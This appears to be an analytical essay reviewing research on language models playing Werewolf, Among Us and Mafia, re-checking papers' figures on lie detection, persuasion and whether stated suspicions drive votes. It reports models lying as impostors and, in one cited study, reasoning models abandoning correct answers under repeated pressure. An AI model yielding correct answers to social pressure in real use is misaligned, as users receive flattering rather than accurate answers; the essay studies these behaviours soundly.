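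There is also a problem with the percentages. Yuan and colleagues classify each checkable claim as true, false, a near miss or right except for the room. When Gemini played the impostor against a Claude crew, 35% of its claims were true and 20% were false. Near misses were rare, so about 45% would have to be right except for the room, compared with only about 10% against the other two crews. Most likely, Yuan and colleagues scored games with no checkable claims as zero and included them in the averages, which would make the four percentages add up to less than 100%.

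If they did the same for caught lies, the 75.2% is too low. Claude crews appeared to catch only 46.7% of lies when facing Gemini or another Claude, the two cases where the categories leave a large share unaccounted for. Against GPT-5.5, where the true and false shares add up to 97%, they caught 81.7%. Claude's low average may therefore be due more to missing data than to gullibility.

### Voting in silence

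In *SocialGrid*, Shindo, Lin and colleagues (2026) removed discussion from the game to test inference from behaviour without letting persuasive speech make up for poor observation. Their players move around a grid, complete tasks and watch each other, then vote.

Removing the talk was not enough to isolate that ability, because many models could barely find their way around. Even the best, GPT-OSS-120B, completed only about half of its tasks without help. Shindo and colleagues therefore added a "Planning Oracle", a program that suggests each player's next move without hinting at who the impostors are.

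With this help, six open-weight models played games with five crew members and two impostors. Crew members voted for an impostor 29.9% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing among the six other players. That 33% baseline can be too low, because impostors can kill crew members before a vote. After one such death, two of a voter's five remaining targets are impostors, so guessing would be right 40% of the time.

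The players also rated how much they trusted each other. Shindo and colleagues scored these ratings with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated suspicion and the truth, which is 1 for an impostor and 0 for a crew member. Against GPT-OSS-120B, most models scored around 0.33, about the same as picking random numbers between 0 and 1. Reporting a suspicion of one third for everybody would score 0.22 (lower is better):

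(1/3) × (2/3)² + (2/3) × (1/3)² = 0.22

These models would have done better by ignoring everything they saw. Nobody had spoken to them, so persuasion cannot explain the result. But they are much weaker than the models Patel tested, so current models may do better.

The design of the game may explain some of the poor results. A crew member who was never near a killing has little evidence, and without discussion it cannot learn from someone who was. The models cited a lack of evidence in 15.7% of votes. Shindo and colleagues did not calculate how often a perfect reasoner with the same observations could have identified an impostor, so it is unclear how far the models fell short. They also note that the impostors may have won so often partly because of settings such as the waiting time between kills.

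They attribute the failures to models relying on superficial cues, such as a player's erratic movement. Votes that used such cues made up 62.8% of the total and were right 43.9% of the time, which is better than guessing. Overall accuracy would be 27.6% even if every other vote were wrong. The other votes would have to be right just 6% of the time for overall accuracy to be only 29.9%. Averaging over match-ups rather than votes may account for part of the discrepancy, but the figures only weakly support the explanation.

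### Whether success in silence would implicate the talk

Suppose a model votes for a wolf 60% of the time when it reads the records of many games without the speeches, but only 50% of the time when it reads the speeches too. Did the speeches cause the drop?

A clever lie would fool an ideal listener in some games, but over many games, hearing the speeches cannot make its votes less accurate. If a model votes correctly 60% of the time without the speeches and 50% with them, it is handling the speeches badly.

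If accuracy drops when the speeches are added to the silent record, the cause could be something other than persuasion. The speeches also make the prompt longer, so the model may lose track of the votes and deaths that it used successfully before. Or it may have a mistaken idea of how often wolves accuse their partners, which affects its answers only when someone makes an accusation. A third version, which adds neutral summaries of the speeches to the silent record, would help separate these causes. If accuracy also drops with the summaries, the way the players spoke was not the only problem.

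A model that is equally accurate with and without the speeches may still be swayed by them, because the honest players may have helped it as often as the wolves fooled it.

### Supplying one step at a time

Another approach keeps the talk and breaks the deduction into steps. The evaluator asks the model about each step separately, then gives it the correct answer to one step and checks whether its other answers improve. In a simple version of the Witch's mistake, she saved player 5, and player 3 now claims to have been the wolves' target.

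| What the question tests | Question | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Events | Whom did you save last night? | Player 5 |
| Rules | How many players can the wolves attack in a night? | One |
| Others' knowledge | Who else knows that player 5 was the target? | The wolves |
| Inference | Can player 3's claim be true? | No |

If the Witch answers the last question correctly only after the evaluator tells her whom she saved, she had probably lost track of the event. If she answers it correctly only after hearing the rule, a rule reminder should correct failures like hers. If she answers all four questions correctly and still trusts player 3, her mistake comes from how she uses what she knows.

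Researchers also test some of these steps outside games. Ai2's *StateBench* (2026) measures how well models keep track of changing facts in long documents, such as who holds a knife after one character in a mystery gives it to another. A model that fails at this would struggle with a long game even if every player told the truth.

Keeping track of who knows what is a separate skill. Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Sally-Anne*, had pairs of models try to settle on the same answer when one might know things that the other did not. Only the most advanced models succeeded. Most failures came from losing track of who knew what, such as treating private knowledge as shared. A Seer who made this mistake might expect the village to act on a night check that the Seer had never announced.

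A model can also know what another player believes but fail to use that knowledge. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) uses tests such as SimpleToM, which has two-sentence stories where someone is unaware of an important fact, such as a hidden defect in a grocery item. In separate questions, the model has to say whether the person is likely to know the fact, predict what they will do, or judge their behaviour. The paper also supplies answered questions as help and warns that these may contain facts relevant to the new question. The Witch's case has the same problem, because telling her that player 5 was the only target nearly gives away the final answer.

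How much an answer helps also depends on the other steps. Suppose a model must get the events, the rule and the inference right, and its errors are independent:

overall accuracy = events × rule × inference

If the model's three steps are 90%, 95% and 80% accurate, it is right 68% of the time. Supplying the events raises this to 76%, a gain of about 8 points. If its inference were only 40% accurate, supplying the events would gain less than 4 points, even though the model tracked them just as badly. A small gain from supplying the correct result of a step therefore doesn't prove that the model did that step well.

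### A player who wants to be voted out

Some versions of Werewolf add a Jester, who belongs to neither side and wins by being voted out. A model may repeat this simple rule correctly without working out that a player who acts suspiciously could be a Jester trying to get voted out.

Consider a seven-player game with two wolves, a Jester and four villagers, one of whom is the observer. Suppose that on a given day a wolf does something suspicious with probability 0.2, a villager with probability 0.1 and the Jester, who wants votes, with probability 0.8. If one of the six other players acts suspiciously, the chances are:

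| Role | Number of players | Chance before | Chance after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wolf | 2 | 33% | 27% |
| Jester | 1 | 17% | 53% |
| Villager | 3 | 50% | 20% |

The suspicious behaviour makes the player less likely to be a wolf. If a fourth villager replaced the Jester, the same behaviour would raise the chance that the player is a wolf from 33% to 50%. A model that votes for the player in both games is probably applying a habit from ordinary Werewolf to a game where it doesn't work.

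The mistake is even clearer for a wolf, who knows the suspicious player is not its partner. Given that knowledge, there is a 67% chance that the player is the Jester, so helping to vote the player out would probably lose the wolf the game.

The Jester can also provoke the vote through talk, by making a clumsy false claim or picking a fight. To separate the two causes, the evaluator could give the model a plain list of what each player did and ask three questions: who wins if the village votes out the Jester, how the Jester would try to behave, and whom to vote for. A wrong answer to the first question means the model has the rule wrong. If only the second answer is wrong, the model knows the rule but misjudges the Jester's incentives. If both answers are right but the vote is wrong, the model failed to apply its beliefs about the Jester when voting. No one talked it into that vote, because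 the list contains no speeches.

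## When a model suspects the right player and votes for another

A villager who hears a wolf lie must do three things to act on the lie: notice that the statement is false, conclude that the speaker is probably a wolf, and vote to eliminate the speaker. A villager can catch a lie and still have little reason to suspect the speaker, because villagers lie too, for example by posing as the Seer to draw the wolves' attack away from the real one. A villager can also be almost sure who the wolf is and still vote for someone else. When the crews in Yuan and colleagues' games failed to vote out an impostor after a checkable lie, they could have failed at any of these steps.

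Under the definitions used here, a failure at the vote is not a reasoning failure, because the model's conclusion about the roles is right. It is also not persuasion in the strict sense of changing what a listener believes. If a model votes for B only because another player ordered it to, the order has swayed its vote without convincing it that B is a wolf.

### Suspicion at three moments

Suppose five players are left and one of them, C, is a wolf. An evaluator has four models each play the same villager, and all four vote for B, who is innocent. Each cell gives the model's suspicion of C first and of B second. The other two players share the remainder.

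| Model | Before discussion | After discussion | At the vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20, 0.50 | 0.20, 0.50 | 0.20, 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.60, 0.20 | 0.25, 0.60 | 0.25, 0.60 |
| 3 | 0.60, 0.20 | 0.65, 0.15 | 0.65, 0.15 |
| 4 | 0.60, 0.20 | 0.65, 0.15 | 0.30, 0.55 |

Model 1 suspected B before the day's discussion began, so that discussion did not cause its mistake, although an earlier one may have. Model 2 changed its mind during the discussion, with or without good reason. Model 3 suspected C throughout but voted for another player. Model 4 changed its mind while the other players were announcing their votes, and an evaluator who stopped asking whom it suspected after the discussion would confuse it with Model 3.

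Measuring belief shifts after accusations, as Yang and colleagues did, can separate the first two models but not the last two.

### Judging statements one at a time

Agarwal, Rana and colleagues (2025), in *WOLF*, studied the first two steps in 100 eight-player games of Werewolf. After each statement, the speaker privately labelled it honest or deceptive, and the other players judged it and rated their suspicion from 0 to 1. The program kept a running score for each pair of players:

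new score = 0.7 × latest rating + 0.3 × old score

If a listener's score for a player is 0.2 and it rates the player's next remark at 0.9, the score rises to 0.69. One harmless statement, rated 0.2, then lowers the score to 0.35, so the score mostly reflects the last thing the player said.

Agarwal and colleagues report that 72% of the statements listeners flagged were deceptive and that 52% of all judgments were correct, but their own counts give 77% and 57%. Either way, the listeners did poorly. Speakers had labelled the statement deceptive in 72% of the judgments, so a listener who flagged everything would have been right 72% of the time.

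The labels are also a weak guide to who is a wolf. Villagers labelled 71% of their own statements deceptive and wolves labelled 76% of theirs, since the label covers withholding information as well as lying. Recognising a "deceptive" statement should therefore multiply the odds that its speaker is a wolf by only about 1.06. These figures are rough. They come from a table of 324 statements, about ten games' worth, whereas in the abstract the total is 7,320 and wolves deceived in 31% of their turns.

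Suspicion of wolves rose from about 52% in the early rounds to 62% by the end, while suspicion of villagers stayed near 45%. Yet the wolves won 70 games and the village 10, with no winner in the rest. By the figures in another table, the village had already failed at the second step, before acting on its suspicions. Villagers ended their games suspecting wolves at 46%, less than the Doctor (52%) or the Seer (54%).

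### Beliefs before and after a meeting

*Towards Socially Intelligent Multi-Agent Systems* (Mirakhor, 2026) presents AmongUs-X, a version of Among Us in which 21 models played 8,718 games. The program questions every living player twice in each meeting, once before anyone speaks and once just before the vote. Each player states the probability that each other player is an impostor and divides its voting intention among the living players and the option to skip.

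| Measure | Calculation |
|---|---|
| Detection skill | 1 minus the Brier score of a player's stated suspicions |
| Deceptive efficacy | The crew's average suspicion of an impostor before the discussion, minus the same average after it |
| Social influence | The change in the other players' average voting intentions |
| Belief volatility | The change in one player's suspicions, rescaled to add up to 1 |

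The last two measures use the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the earlier distribution *P* and the later one *Q*:

JSD = H(*M*) − ½ [H(*P*) + H(*Q*)]

Here *M* is the average of *P* and *Q*, and H is entropy, which measures in bits how spread out a distribution is. The result is 0 if nothing changed and 1 if the two distributions don't overlap. A player who goes from certainty about B to an even split between B and C scores 0.31.

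Neither volatility nor social influence can identify a player who is easily swayed. Volatility is the same whether good evidence or a lie changed the player's suspicions, and it is zero for a player who doubles every suspicion. Each speaker's social influence score includes the whole shift in the other players' suspicions, even though those players all heard several speakers.

Detection skill should be measured against the same baseline as the SocialGrid ratings, equal suspicion of everyone. In games with one impostor and four crew members, a suspicion of 0.25 for everyone would score 0.81 while all the players were alive. The models averaged 0.87, and the crew won 94% of these games. In the harder games, with two impostors and four crew members, a suspicion of 0.40 for everyone would score 0.76. The models averaged 0.75, so the crew's beliefs were on average no better than equal suspicion,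 and the crew won 46% of these games.

The program also checks claims about locations against the game's log and flags false ones in listeners' prompts with "LIE DETECTED". It offers impostors ready-made lies and rejects speeches that would expose them as impostors. The results are therefore little evidence of how well models notice lies without help.

### Why impostors' wins do not measure deception

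Mirakhor rated 20 of the models separately in each role, using the log-odds of their win rates against other models. Crew ratings correlated strongly with detection skill (*r* = 0.81). Impostor ratings correlated weakly with deceptive efficacy (*r* = 0.22, interval −0.10 to 0.42). Two more elaborate rating systems gave lower correlations for deception, 0.19 and 0.17.

A crew usually wins by voting out the impostors, which requires knowing who they are. An impostor can win without changing anyone's mind, by killing quickly or surviving until time runs out. Accordingly, impostor ratings followed a combined measure of kills and survival more closely (*r* = 0.47), though this measure still explains only about 22% of the variation between models.

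For all 21 models, discussion made the crew more suspicious of the impostor on average, by between 0.005 and 0.167. Mirakhor concludes that impostors win without successfully deceiving anyone, but that claim is too strong, because a skilled liar may just slow the rise in suspicion. Ideal listeners become more suspicious of a real impostor on average whenever a discussion contains useful evidence, however well the impostor lies. Average suspicion could fall only if the crew reasoned badly about what was said. Replaying the meeting with the impostor silent would show how much the impostor's talk slowed the rise.

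Crew ratings correlated just as strongly with how much the crew agreed on a target (*r* = 0.83). A crew member who identifies the impostor achieves little if the others vote for someone else. But none of the thesis's eight measures compares a player's top suspect with that player's own vote.

### How often votes follow suspicion

*MafiaScope* (Karpov, Grigorenko and Ayuyev, 2026) compares players' votes with their rankings of suspects. In 30 games of Mafia played by DeepSeek in Russian, village-side players voted for the suspect they had just ranked highest in 176 of 204 cases (86%). Choosing at random would have matched 24% of the time.

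GPT-4o-mini's votes matched its suspicions over 95% of the time, so it would have gained little from following them even more closely. But its suspicions were less accurate. By the second round, it correctly identified about 30% of the living Mafia members, compared with 62.5% for DeepSeek.

In one of the mismatches, a player called Gray correctly reported that Logan was Mafia, described Bailey as a villager, and then voted for Bailey.

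Bailey's reported suspicions in the same game varied with the question. After two Mafia members criticised Gray, Bailey ranked Gray as the most suspicious player but labelled Gray a villager with 75% confidence. If that means a 25% chance of being Mafia, the two answers conflict, because at least two of the five other living players were Mafia, so the top suspect should have had at least a 40% chance of being Mafia. Bailey then voted for Gray, which fits the ranking but not the label.

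### When a vote against one's belief is sound

Suppose again that five players are left, one of them a wolf, and that a tie eliminates nobody. An observer suspects C at 0.50, B at 0.35, D at 0.10 and E at 0.05. Two players have voted for B and two for D. A vote for C would leave the tie in place, and the wolf would kill someone that night. A vote for B has a 35% chance of removing the wolf. Unless the protector blocks a kill, the village gets exactly one more chance if the wolf survives the vote, whichever way the observer votes. Voting for B is therefore better, even though C is more likely to be the wolf.

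Players often support one another's proposals. In two elimination games in *SocialGym* (2026), after a player called for a vote against someone, 65% of the others' votes went to that person, compared with 24% by chance. Some of those voters may already have had the same target in mind. Strong models also switched to another player's proposal when their own proposal lost support. They may have been coordinating well or yielding to a majority, and a record of whom they suspected would help distinguish the two.

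A tactical vote can still be based on a mistake about the other players. In the DeepSeek games, players predicted 1,105 times that another player suspected them, but those players' own reports showed suspicion only 420 times. A villager who overestimates this danger may vote with the majority for protection it does not need.

*Auditing Belief-Conditioned LLM Agents in Hidden-Information Social Deduction Games* sorts votes that differ from a recommended target into three kinds. For example, a villager who ignores a strong suspect without a reason makes a harmful deviation. A villager who has noticed something in the talk that the recommendation missed makes a justified override, and a wolf who votes against its partner to look innocent makes a strategic deviation. The paper leaves large-scale classification to future work, so it does not show how common each kind is.

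### Compliant models in Werewolf

*Persuasive and Compliant Tendencies Predict Group Decision-Making in Humans and Language Models* (He, Huang and colleagues, 2026) examines whether models inclined to go along with others play better. Twelve models answered 70 questions about how they would act in everyday decisions, on a scale from 0 (compliant) to 100 (persuasive). All scored between 86.0 and 94.6, so the "compliant" models were only slightly less assertive than the rest. The questionnaire also doesn't measure how often a model gives way during a game.

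Each model then played 72 games of Werewolf with random roles. Among the models He and colleagues compare, the more compliant ones won 54 to 57% of their games and the more persuasive ones won 40 to 51%. The more compliant models were also better at identifying roles. Each win rate has a standard error of about 6 points. The models also differ in general ability, which could explain both results.

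He and colleagues also conclude that compliance helps wolves hide. They ran 20 games with each of six fixed role assignments. The wolves won 45% of games in two assignments where they were more compliant models and 10% in two where they were more persuasive ones. But judging from the published hit rates, the same highly compliant wolves, from Zhipu and ByteDance, played in two of the six assignments, winning 45% of games in one and 20% in the other. The wolves that won only 10% were GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.1, both fairly old models. Chance, ability and the choice of villagers could all have contributed to the differences in win rates.

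In another 20 games, one person joined seven models. The person's side won seven of ten games when the person was on the village's side and eight of ten when the person was a wolf. People had scored higher than the models on compliance, so He and colleagues see the same pattern here, but ten games per side are too few to show that compliance was the reason.

### Holding an answer under repeated challenge

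A wolf may repeat an accusation for days without adding a reason. Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *Consistency of Large Reasoning Models Under Multi-Turn Attacks*, tested something similar with nine reasoning models and 700 multiple-choice questions. Whenever a model answered correctly, they followed up with eight challenges in random order. Eight of the nine models were more consistent than the older GPT-4o, but they varied widely. GPT-OSS gave up its answer at some point on 5% of the questions it had got right, and Claude 4.5 did so on 52%.

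Li, Krishnan and Padman sorted the failures mainly by the challenge that preceded them. They emphasise that self-doubt and social conformity account for half of all failures, but some labels cover more challenges than others:

| Label | Challenges it covers | Failures | Failures per challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-doubt | "Are you sure?" and plain disagreement | 338 | 169 |
| Suggestion hijacking | A suggested wrong answer | 155 | 155 |
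| Emotional susceptibility | Disappointment and rudeness | 278 | 139 |
| Social conformity | Expert, majority and false agreement | 337 | 112 |

The remaining 239 failures fall under "reasoning fatigue", which covers repeated or late changes of answer. Suggesting a specific wrong answer did more harm per challenge than the average appeal to social pressure. This may matter in Werewolf, where nearly every accusation names a target.

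The results apply only partly to games, even apart from the extra deference that models may show to users. The models had already answered correctly and the challenges contained almost no evidence, so holding firm was usually right. An accusation in a game, however, can be real evidence. A model that changed its answer may also have either changed its mind or merely gone along with the user. An evaluator could distinguish the two in a game by repeating an accusation over several rounds and recording the model's private suspicion and its vote each time.

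### Whether the stated belief drove the vote

All of these comparisons assume that a model's stated belief is related to its vote. But the model may give a plausible number when asked and choose its vote in some other way. Its written reasoning may also not reflect how it chose its vote.

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested whether one underlying belief could predict a model's decisions. They took 500 positions from Werewolf games and asked each model 16 separate questions about whether a certain player was the werewolf. One asked for a probability, two for a rating and 13 for a decision, such as whether to vote the player out if this were the last round. They then estimated a single degree of belief *z* for each position and linked it to each decision:

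log-odds of acting = α + β × log-odds of *z*

A larger β means that decisions follow beliefs more closely. If α is 0 and *z* is 0.7, a model with a β of 4 votes against the suspect 97% of the time, while a model with a β of 0.5 does so only 60% of the time. For the most capable models, the stated probability alone achieved over 90% of the predictive performance of all the other answers combined. Weak models' reports were much less informative, and some of these models needed more certainty when the same choice was presented as a bet.

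This is good evidence that strong models' stated beliefs are useful, but a stated belief can predict a vote without causing it, because the same information could produce both. The votes were also hypothetical, with no other players to impress or coordinate with, so the link between belief and vote may be weaker in a real game.

Mirakhor answers the objection by arguing that the reports in AmongUs-X are well calibrated. When models played against each other, the average gap between stated suspicion and the actual share of impostors was below 0.02. However, a player who always stated the overall share of impostors would also be well calibrated, even with no idea who the impostors were. Calibration also does not show that a belief guided a vote.

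Mirakhor also asked 11 open-weight models whether a player was the impostor and measured the probabilities they gave to "yes" and "no" as the next word. These probabilities and the models' written numbers agreed on the top suspect, which suggests that the suspicion does not depend on writing out a number. But in games between copies of one model, the yes-or-no probabilities were off by 0.22 to 0.42. Mirakhor attributes this to small samples, but some models had 9,000 predictions, enough that chance would produce gaps of only about 0.02.

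Asking players what they think can also change how they play. In WOLF, players' ratings feed into their later decisions, and Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that asking players to assess their own honesty may shape their behavior. In the study by He and colleagues, the model gives its belief and its vote in a single reply, so it may adjust one to fit the other.

Karpov and colleagues avoid this by questioning a copy of each player's conversation and never adding the answer to the original. As a check, they ran 120 games with questions and 120 without. The Mafia won 84 games with questions and 89 without, so its win rate was 4 percentage points lower with questions (interval −15 to 7). This check alone could miss a sizeable effect, but because the questions and answers stay in the copy, they have no obvious way to influence play.

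A copy may also reason differently from the original. Smolin and Wilder had models reason about the same position several times before stating a probability. About half of the variation in the answers came from which line of reasoning the model happened to produce. Suppose a model settles on C in 80% of its attempts and on B in the rest. If its report and its vote come from separate attempts, they will disagree 32% of the time (2 × 0.8 × 0.2), even if every vote follows the reasoning behind it. By the same calculation, the 14% of DeepSeek votes that did not match the top suspect could come from a model that settles on the same player in 93% of its attempts.

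Karpov and colleagues measured this variation by asking the same question five times at each of nine saved moments and comparing every pair of answers from the same moment. The two answers named different top suspects in 42 of the 90 pairs, but in none of the 20 pairs taken at a vote. If answers are generally this consistent at votes, most of the mismatched votes are not random, but the evidence comes from only two voting moments. Repeating both the question and the vote at many more voting moments would show how often they disagree by chance.

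A stronger test would change a player's belief and check whether the vote changes too. *Auditing Belief-Conditioned LLM Agents* comes close by giving players suspicion estimates from a separate program. The village's win rate rose from 20.5% to 39%, but the players' actions matched the program's recommendations only about 21% of the time. The estimates were not the players' own beliefs, so this mismatch does not show that players voted against what they believed. The village benefited more when only the wolves received the estimates than when only the village did. The paper therefore leaves open how the estimates affected the games, and it rejects forcing players to follow them when the evidence is weak.
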